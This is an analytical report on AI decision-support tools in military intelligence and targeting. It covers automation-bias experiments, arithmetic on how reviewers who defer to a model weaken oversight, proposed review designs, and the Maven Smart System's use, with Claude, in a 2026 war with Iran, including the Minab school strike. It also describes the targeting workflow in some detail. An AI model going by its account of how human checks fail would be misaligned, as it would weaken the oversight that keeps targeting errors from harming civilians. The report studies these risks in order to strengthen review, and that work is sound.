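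The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) addresses such tools separately, as decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision a person formally makes. It accepts that they can help but says they should support human judgment, not replace it, especially in legal decisions about whom or what to attack. A tool could therefore gather evidence that a building in A is a barracks, but a person must decide whether attacking it is lawful. That person could still decide wrongly if the tool missed a report that families had moved in.

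Viveros Alvarez (2024) was more pessimistic in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, a post on the ICRC's blog. She argued that people cannot properly understand how these systems reach their decisions. She thought that preserving human judgment in systems that can select and engage targets was very difficult at present, and perhaps unattainable.

### Whether final approval is enough

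Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, defended the military's use of AI in its 2026 campaign against Iran. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said in a statement that Democracy Now! broadcast. The official who spoke to NOTUS likewise said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully.

This position has the advantage of making clear who is responsible. Commanders have never been able to check every report behind their staff's advice, but they still answer for their orders. Retired Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

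However, a person can be responsible for a mistake they had no chance to notice. Deptula's distinction is also hard to apply to the 20 reports about A, because the model only supported the analyst, but its selection largely determined the conclusion. The official's assurance to NOTUS covered "critical operational decisions", which may not include choosing the evidence for an assessment.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 doubted that human approval was enough, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They were concerned about weapons that select their own targets, and also about AI that identifies and recommends targets, because faster recommendations leave people less time to intervene.

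This was probably the hearing described in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, an undated notice from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives. The notice lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, but none from the Department of Defense. The disagreement depends on how much time reviewers actually get, which a serving officer could have told Congress.

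Others worry that review takes too long. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC17 News that AI is rapidly increasing the speed at which commanders must observe, orient, decide and act. Joseph Votel, a retired general, favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through data much faster than people, Task & Purpose reported. Neither called for an end to human decisions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in written testimony to Congress in May that tools like Maven "amplify human judgment" and had shortened the targeting process (Stanley, 2026).

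Faster software can still put pressure on the reviewers. Suppose sorting the reports takes five hours and reviewing the result takes one, so review takes up 17% of the total time. If AI cuts the sorting to five minutes, the same review takes up 92%, and a manager who wants to save more time has little else to cut. Saving that hour may be worthwhile if the target is a missile launcher about to move, but it is much harder to justify for an assessment of what A will do over the next 90 days.

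Martin described intelligence as delegation in the CIA's journal in September 2026, and this view helps explain why final approval is a weak check on evidence. Officials delegate the processing of information because they lack the capacity to do it themselves, so they cannot check an assessment by repeating the work. An analyst who gives a model more reports than anyone could read is in a similar position, but can still open the cited reports, sample the rejected ones and look up how the tool did on earlier questions. The official who makes the final decision will rarely have the time or access to do any of this, so these checks have to happen before the assessment leaves the agency.

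## How human reviewers respond to machine advice

Automation bias can lead even a well-placed reviewer to approve a bad draft. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst leaves in a draft's false statement that country A has called up its reservists. In an error of omission, a person misses something the machine did not flag, such as a report of trains booked to take A's troops home. Most experiments measure errors of commission, which are easier to study because researchers only have to show people a wrong answer.

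Both automation bias and aversion have cost lives. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that military practice at the time favoured the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the ship's computer identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*

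### Why a second check has to be independent

Suppose a model makes 1,000 judgments and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer who works independently of the model misses 20% of those errors:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

So 2% of the judgments, or 20 in 1,000, go out wrong. Now suppose the reviewer also defers to the model on 70% of the errors they would otherwise have caught:

0.10 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.076

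This time the reviewer is as able as before but stops only 24 of the 100 errors instead of 80, so 76 wrong judgments go out. The agency might not notice, because its records would still show that a person approved every judgment.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. Suppose 10% of an AI system's outputs are wrong and each reviewer independently misses 20% of the errors. One reviewer would let through errors in 2% of outputs, and two would reduce that to 0.4%. If both also accepted the system's answer without checking it 70% of the time, independently of each other, errors would remain in 5.8% of outputs, nearly three times as many as with one reviewer who always checks. If both reviewers miss the same errors, the second makes no difference.

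Reviewers who distrust the machine too much can also make the results worse. If a model gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers and 100 are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 80 of the errors but overturns 9% of the 900 correct answers adds 81 new errors. The agency ends up with 101 errors, one more than it would have had without the review.

These rates are illustrative, but experiments can measure how often people defer.

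### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

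People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure all reliance on AI, not only mistaken reliance.

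In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%, counting all rounds whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and background in AI. West Point's training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it. The civilians also took the test in 2022, when fewer people had used generative AI.

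The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time and civilians 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the cadets' figure probably includes rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. The figure is based on 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after receiving matching advice would count as having rejected correct advice.

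### Advice from language models

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set it up to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

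Participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

That 80% is far higher than the rates in the aircraft test, perhaps because participants in that test had to answer before seeing the advice, while the puzzle-solvers could ask the chatbot before thinking. The puzzle-solvers may also have consulted it mainly when stuck. The tasks differ too much to separate these explanations.

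AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and the AI's answers were nearly always wrong. In one experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" 44% of the time, while those who could consult it said so 3% of the time. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. The drop in "I don't know" answers was just as strong when the advice appeared unrequested.

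Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a model that failed on these questions, and better models answered most of them correctly. The experiments therefore show how people react to bad advice, not how often they would receive it. That reaction would be a problem in intelligence work, where the best available answer may be "we do not know whether A has decided". An analyst with a fluent estimate on the screen may be less willing to write that.

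Wrong machine advice can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Intelligence analysts could similarly come to trust a tool that answers routine questions correctly for months, then accept its wrong answer in an unusual crisis.

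Doctors have also failed to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with an LLM and 74% for those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

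None of these experiments involved working intelligence analysts. Analysts are trained to doubt sources, and they usually have more than a few seconds to answer. But their answers are often harder to check than the solution to a puzzle, which may make them more likely to defer to a machine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical research, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

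### Explanations, confidence, time and incentives

Giving reasons for an AI's answer does not reliably help people judge it. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested LLM-written analysis of an AI's predictions about people's incomes and reoffending. Three ways of supporting the participants produced no significant difference in accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. A link to the exact sentence in a report is therefore likely to be more useful to an analyst than a paragraph arguing that an attack is coming.

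The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). In this experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, though trusting a better-tested adviser is ordinarily sensible. An agency that tells analysts a tool is "tested" may likewise lead them to trust it more on material the tests never covered, such as intercepts in a rare dialect. Participants in the aircraft studies did not see a probability beside each answer, so the results cannot show whether people would place less trust in a judgment marked 55% than in one marked 95%.

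Time pressure made people less accurate but did not clearly make them more deferential. When Shaw and Nave gave participants 30 seconds per puzzle, accuracy with the chatbot available fell from 51.9% to 38.9%. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% without a time limit. A sceptical analyst still needs enough time to open the cited reports.

Rewards and feedback made the most difference. Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. With both, people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% without them. The experiment did not separate the effects of money and feedback. Money alone helped less in the film experiments. With ten cents at stake on each question, people consulted AI less often and got more answers right, but at most 8% of those with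 AI said "I don't know". Feedback is slow in intelligence work, but an agency could speed it up by mixing past cases with known answers into analysts' work.

### Influence before the conclusion

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, argued in the CIA's journal in June 2026 that reviewing a model's conclusions comes too late. Earlier technologies mostly gave analysts more data or processed it faster. Pfaff calls generative AI the first "cognitive technology" because it also suggests hypotheses, summarises the evidence and helps build an argument. It therefore affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider before anyone reaches a conclusion.

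Suppose an analyst asks a model for possible explanations of country A's troop movements, and it lists an invasion, a border raid and an exercise. The analyst may weigh the three carefully and reject the one the model ranks highest. But if A's leader is really moving loyal troops near the capital to prevent a coup, weighing them carefully is of little use, because the right explanation isn't on the list. A human colleague could narrow the discussion in the same way, but Pfaff replies that a model can influence the reasoning repeatedly, with a consistency and scale that no colleague could match.

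According to Pfaff, analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, and may accept it uncritically when they are busy. They may also converge on mainstream interpretations, although their standards call for alternatives. Pfaff adds that their job may change from interpreting the evidence to judging a machine's interpretation of it.

The experiments support part of this argument. Marcoccia and colleagues showed that AI advice can change whether people think they know enough to answer, a decision that comes before choosing an answer. But their participants received a ready-made question, so the experiments did not test framing. A direct test would give two groups of analysts the same reports, show one group a model's list of hypotheses at the start, and count how many plausible explanations each group considered. Users can also influence the model. Allen and Peterson found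 that a user's stated wish can change a model's analysis.

Pfaff's claim that "AI cannot think" is much weaker. Pfaff supports it partly with an LLM's output that it can generate patterns but not new knowledge. This is poor evidence, because the model may only repeat what its training text says about such models. The claim about new knowledge also looks wrong after AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though whether that counts as thinking depends on the definition. Pfaff may be right that models do not reason through intuition and emotion as people do, but the best forecasting systems now match superforecasters.

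The argument about framing does not depend on this claim. A model that could not think might still leave the coup off the list. Analysts might find a very capable model harder to resist, because they would have good reason to trust it most of the time.

### Loss of skill among junior analysts

Pfaff also worries about how new analysts will learn. Junior analysts traditionally develop judgment by writing drafts and discussing them with a mentor who asks what the evidence supports. If a model writes the draft, they may have fewer of these discussions.

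A survey of software engineers suggests that this concern is plausible. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most respondents said they would not deploy LLM-written code without human review. But about half often turned to an LLM before documentation or colleagues, and junior and mid-level engineers did so noticeably more than senior ones. The survey measured reported habits, not skill, and junior staff may have more questions.

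Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera, reporting that repeatedly deferring to AI can make doctors worse at the procedure when they work without it. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that people given fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. Neither finding shows how quickly an analyst's judgment would decline, or whether practice would restore it.

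Even a modest decline in skill would weaken later reviews. In the earlier calculation, an independent reviewer who missed 20% of the model's errors let an error through in 2% of cases. If today's juniors become reviewers who miss 40%, that rate will rise to 4%, even if they never defer to the model. Some loss of skill may be acceptable, such as slower manual searching, if the tools search well. The ability to notice that the model has left out a possible explanation is harder to give up, because reviewers need it most when the model fails. An agency could track these skills by having junior analysts write some assessments without AI and comparing their grades with those of earlier cohorts.

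### Tested and proposed review designs

| Design | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment first | The analyst records an answer before seeing the model's | Tested outside intelligence work; reduces over-reliance |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | A second person decides when the first disagrees with the model | Tested on existing data, including forecasts |
| Labelled AI contributions | The draft marks what the model wrote and gives the prompts | Proposed by Pfaff |
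| Mandatory dissent | Someone must argue against the main judgment | Proposed by Pfaff for work done with AI |
| AI training | Analysts learn what the tools can do and how they fail | Proposed for analysts; indirect evidence from cadets |

Recording a human judgment first has the most direct support. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which asking people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. An analyst could write down the probability that A will attack, the main reasons and any alternative explanations before opening the model's draft. This would also limit the model's influence on how the analyst frames the problem. It would help less with omissions if the analyst had read only the reports that the model's search returned.

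The hybrid confirmation tree extends this idea to a second person. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe the procedure:

1. One person and a machine answer a yes-or-no question independently.
2. If they agree, that answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person makes an independent judgment, which decides the matter.

If each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability:

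h × m + h × (1 − m) × h + (1 − h) × m × h

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the machine are both right, only the first person is right, and only the machine is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the result is:

0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 ≈ 83%

This is better than the machine alone or a majority vote of three people (78%). It also needs 1.38 people per question on average, compared with 2.42 for a vote that stops once two people agree.

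The advantage depends on the first person and the machine reaching their answers independently. In this example, both are wrong 6% of the time, and nobody else checks those answers. If both relied on the same misleading reports, that share would grow. If the first person saw the machine's answer and always adopted it, there would be no disagreements, and accuracy would fall to the machine's 80%.

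Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets, two of them on forecasting. On 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, with a statistical model as the machine, it was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority. On 422 ForecastBench questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the machine, it was 4.5 points more accurate. However, the machine alone was more accurate than the procedure in all six datasets. The procedure's main benefit is therefore that it keeps a person involved while losing less accuracy and using less staff time than a vote among people. Keeping a person involved may still be worthwhile, because average accuracy on past questions doesn't guarantee that the machine will do well in an unfamiliar crisis.

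The study was also a reanalysis of old answers, not a trial in a working office. It turned probabilities into yes-or-no answers, so a person's 51% and 99% counted the same, and a 30% chance of war counted as "no". An agency could partly correct for this by setting the machine to answer "yes" whenever it estimates the chance of an attack at above, say, 20%. When the machine answered "yes", both people would have to answer "no" to stop the warning. This would catch more real attacks but cause more false alarms.

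Labelling AI contributions would help an auditor trace a mistake, but it may not make readers more careful. The cadets changed their answers almost equally often in response to AI advice (6.5%) and human advice (6.1%). A label that gives the tool's record on similar questions might be more useful than the label "AI-generated" alone.

Mandatory dissent could expose a missing explanation, such as the coup. But a dissenter who uses the same model may get the same short list of alternatives, and one who must object to everything may be easy to ignore. Pfaff also recommends using several models, although their errors are often correlated, and investigating later whether AI contributed to mistaken assessments.

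*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) proposes training that teaches analysts to ask what questions a tool can answer, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and what its output represents. The essay does not test this training. The cadets' results are encouraging, but in the nine-country survey people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than those with almost none, so a short introduction might make analysts too trusting. An agency could test the training by planting known errors in practice drafts and removing important reports from the search results, then comparing how many errors and how many omissions analysts catch before and after the course.

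## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war

The US air war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best-documented case of LLMs in wartime intelligence work. US forces used the Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude, to combine intelligence data and plan strikes. Officials have spoken openly about how heavily they used the system but have said much less about what it produced. Most of what is known about the war's deadliest reported strike, on a primary school, comes from unnamed sources.

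### How the system works

The Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over soon afterwards. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the Maven Smart System is only one of the project's products. Others, such as computer-vision models that label objects in imagery, feed data into it.

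Users of the Maven Smart System work from a map that combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, called the system "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. In 2024, the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Analysts used to gather this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said gathering it took about 97% of their time and left 3% for analysis.

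In the department's public demonstrations, a user can go from spotting a target to striking it within one program:

1. A computer-vision model finds a possible target in video or a satellite image and draws a yellow box around it.
2. The user checks the label and selects the target.
3. The software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the target, using measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
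4. The user chooses one and orders the strike.
5. The user watches the result through drones or satellites and assesses the damage.

The software can also send orders directly to weapons systems. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, it first sent fire orders to a rocket launcher in a 2020 test. By 2023 it was generating artillery missions in real operations.

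None of these five steps requires an LLM. Maven uses LLMs through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Unpublished Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe separate tools for analysing uploaded documents, giving assistants access to an organisation's data, and building LLM-powered functions without code. An LLM also helps staff search the rules on what they may share with allies. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS reports that Claude had powered all of Maven's LLM functions up to the time of its analysis.

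If these assistants work like other agents, an officer might ask which air-defence radars near the coast have moved since yesterday, and Claude would search the databases and summarise the results. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that LLMs can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and suggest courses of action. Interpreting intent is a very different task from detecting a radar, so a good record at detection is no evidence of skill at interpretation.

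### From the commander's request to the strike order

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the targeting process in six steps, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists tasks that AI tools can assist with. The table places these tasks in the steps where they seem to fit, but it is not known how far CENTCOM automated each task.

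| Step | What software can contribute | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| A commander asks for options in a given scenario | Information on the current situation | The aim and the scenario |
| Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools | Combined data, labelled objects, summaries of reports | Which list a site belongs on |
| A weapons specialist matches munitions to targets | Ranked weapons, estimates of collateral damage | Which munition to use |
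| A lawyer advises on the consequences of strikes | Estimates of collateral damage | What legal advice to give |
| Planning staff turn the database into a war plan | Draft courses of action, simulations | Which targets matter most, and in what order |
| Operations staff issue orders to units | Matching of units to targets, coordination of strikes | Who strikes what, and when |

People make decisions at every step, and Defense One reports that department policy still requires people to select all targets. But the later decisions depend heavily on the second step. If the database lists a school as a naval building, the weapons specialist can choose a missile suited to that building and the lawyer can advise correctly on the facts supplied. An estimate of collateral damage might count civilians in the neighbouring houses but omit the children in the school.

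Much of this work took place before the war. A letter that Senator Kaine's office (2026) published in July refers to "preselected lists of targets" for the first strikes. The rate of strikes is therefore a poor guide to how long anyone spent checking each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but staff may have had weeks or years to review them. They would have had much less time for targets found during the fighting. In *How the military is using AI in war*, retired Admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the turnaround for the next strike was potentially under four hours.

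### The usage and speed figures

Many of the best-known numbers come from officials or Palantir, who have reasons to present the system as a success. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* gives the department's usage figures, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives the White House's count of targets.

| Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours | CSIS; RUSI refers to it as a claim |
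| About 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Officials: the White House and Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief |
| About 20 billion tokens in one day at the peak | Official: a department spokesperson |
| Use in one month up 38% on unclassified networks and 89% on classified ones | Official: a department spokesperson |
| Hours or days of work done in seconds | Official: Admiral Brad Cooper, head of CENTCOM |
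| LLMs make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision | Unnamed intelligence official, in Manson's book |
| Number of users doubled every six months for over two years | Vendor: Palantir |

The count of 13,000 targets works out to about 342 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. CSIS calls that first-day total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Even if CSIS is right, software was not the only cause, because the number of targets a military can strike also depends on its aircraft, its missiles and how long it has had to plan.

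The strongest evidence of greater efficiency comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. But an exercise is easier than a war in many ways, and matching a team's speed does not show that the targets are right.

The token figure measures how much text LLMs processed, not how much analysis they completed. Peak daily use rose by 4,425% to 20 billion tokens, so it had been about 440 million before the surge. CSIS used Palantir's growth claim to estimate that Maven had roughly 80,000 users. If so, 20 billion tokens is 250,000 per user, about what Breaking Defense describes as a heavy day's use for someone who writes code with AI. Agents may account for much of this, because they can reread the same material at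 every step of a task. The department declined to give examples of what this use produced in the war.

None of these figures measures accuracy either. According to Air Force Times, a 2024 Bloomberg report included Pentagon data showing that Maven recognised objects less accurately than human analysts. Those data may no longer apply to the computer vision that CENTCOM used against Iran, and they did not cover Claude.

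### Conflicting accounts of Claude's role

Some press reports say Claude played a large part in choosing targets. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that CENTCOM used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare writes that Claude and Maven together can list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists after reviewing damage reports, all within minutes.

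Others describe a more limited role. A source directly familiar with Claude's military capabilities told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting process. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One calls Claude an add-on, partly because Maven could combine data and assess damage before LLMs existed. Again relying on Joshi, it reports that Claude helps coordinate the other tools and gives the user a simpler way to operate them.

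These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If an officer asks for Iran's missile batteries in order of importance, Claude might send the request to older software and present the list it returns. A journalist could fairly describe Claude's role there as either helping to identify targets or serving as an interface. The claim that Claude itself suggested 1,000 targets goes further and has weaker support. It may combine two separate facts, that US forces struck about 1,000 targets and that Claude was part of the system they used.

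The best official evidence of Claude's role is a spokesperson's statement to Breaking Defense that Maven can search large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Claude probably did this work, since it powered Maven's LLM functions. Even if Claude is described as an interface, it can still affect what officers know. For example, an officer who reads its summary of 50 reports may never learn that one of them mentioned a school.

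### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran without providing evidence, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). By 11 March, a preliminary US inquiry had found the United States responsible, two US officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026).

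Reports of the death toll differ. On 11 March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, while The Intercept reported at least 175 people, most of them children. A July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) referred to at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026). But in March Chatham House quoted Iran's figure as at least 168 people in total, so later reports may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

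In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran gave a lower total of 157 dead, including 123 children. It concluded that two US cruise missiles had hit the school and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That article quotes the mission describing the crime as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission on a different crime, launching an indiscriminate attack. The two quotations may refer to different strikes, because the mission also investigated a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd.

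According to Anzalone, the mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. This is compatible with a mistake in the target data, because forces can deliberately aim at a building they wrongly believe belongs to the enemy.

The US military does not appear to have published its own findings by early December. Investigators submitted them to CENTCOM in April, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years, according to Egypt Independent. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, a plan also covered in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

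### Bad data, too little time or a model's error

Bad data is the best-supported explanation. The school building had once been part of the military base, but a fence separated the two by 2016. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) apparently missed the change. DIA had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles, which may help explain why nobody corrected the record.

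The US government had the correct information. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who chose the targets, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report. The New Arab reported that a source told CNN a separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes, but that its findings had not reached the database. Many of these accounts come from people familiar with the same inquiry, so they may not be independent. But outsiders can check the satellite images, which also show the fence and a separate entrance for the school.

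Three sources told CNN that the targeting software displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Outdated data therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The bypassed warnings are the main evidence that staff had too little time, or thought they did. Defense One argues more broadly that Maven lets the military find targets faster than people can validate them.

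The United States helped choose when the war began, and the first targets were on lists prepared in advance. If comparing old and new satellite images took an hour per target, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in two and a half eight-hour days. The real time per target is not public and may be much longer. Even so, a shortage of time before a planned attack results partly from a decision about how much checking to do.

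A shortage of staff may also have mattered. EconoTimes reported that people involved in the internal review had told Bloomberg that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the school site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Senators wrote that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut civilian-harm staff at the regional commands by over 90%, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Representative Crow's office cited a report by the department's inspector general that the administration had defunded civilian-protection programmes required by Congress. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public information showed a school at the site, so a reviewer told to look for civilian use would have had a good chance of noticing it, though none of this proves that another specialist would have done so.

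There is no public evidence that Claude or any other model mistook the school for a base. Investigators considered whether AI was to blame, and officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" rather than new technology. CBS News could not establish whether Claude played any part in the strike. Lawfare points out that US forces killed ten civilians in a mistaken strike in Afghanistan in 2021, years before the dispute over Claude, and blames the department's practices for such errors.

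The Maven system as a whole may still have contributed to the strike. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, that Maven recommended it for attack, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. If they are right, Maven repeated an outdated label, and automation bias helped the error go uncorrected. Klare writes that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, although he calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

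Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry, but it fits the other accounts. Human approval would do little to explain the mistake, because a person can approve a target without knowing that its label is ten years old. To establish how much Maven contributed, investigators would need to publish its record for the site, showing when the warnings appeared, who dismissed them, and whether Maven's search tools could reach the 2019 note.

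### Expansion after the first strikes

The department was making Maven permanent while it investigated the strike. In a memo on 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), he promised "stable funding and resourcing", and every regional command already used the system. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven to Stanley's office. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

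The choice of LLM is less settled because a contract dispute with Anthropic led the government to order Claude's removal. Palantir says its software can work with other models, though any replacement would need new testing.

By September the department was extending Maven to logistics, supply chains, budgets and force readiness, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Stanley said the war had shown that planners needed a better 90-day picture of their munitions. A wrong stock count is usually easier to discover than a wrong target, because someone can check the warehouse. But if planners use that count to decide which strikes are possible, an error can affect the options a commander sees.

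In June 2026 the Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War, announced a more ambitious tool, Agent Network, in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents are meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The tool builds on Palantir's work and on software from Lumbra, a company led by military and intelligence veterans. The department says the tool does not autonomously select or strike targets, and promises testing and oversight. The announcement gives no test results.

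Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports doubts about it. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, has argued that LLMs must fail on tasks that need more computation than they can perform. This argument is weaker for agents, which can work in many steps and pass calculations to other software. An intelligence security official at the department, who is not part of the project, said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. Defense One reports that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

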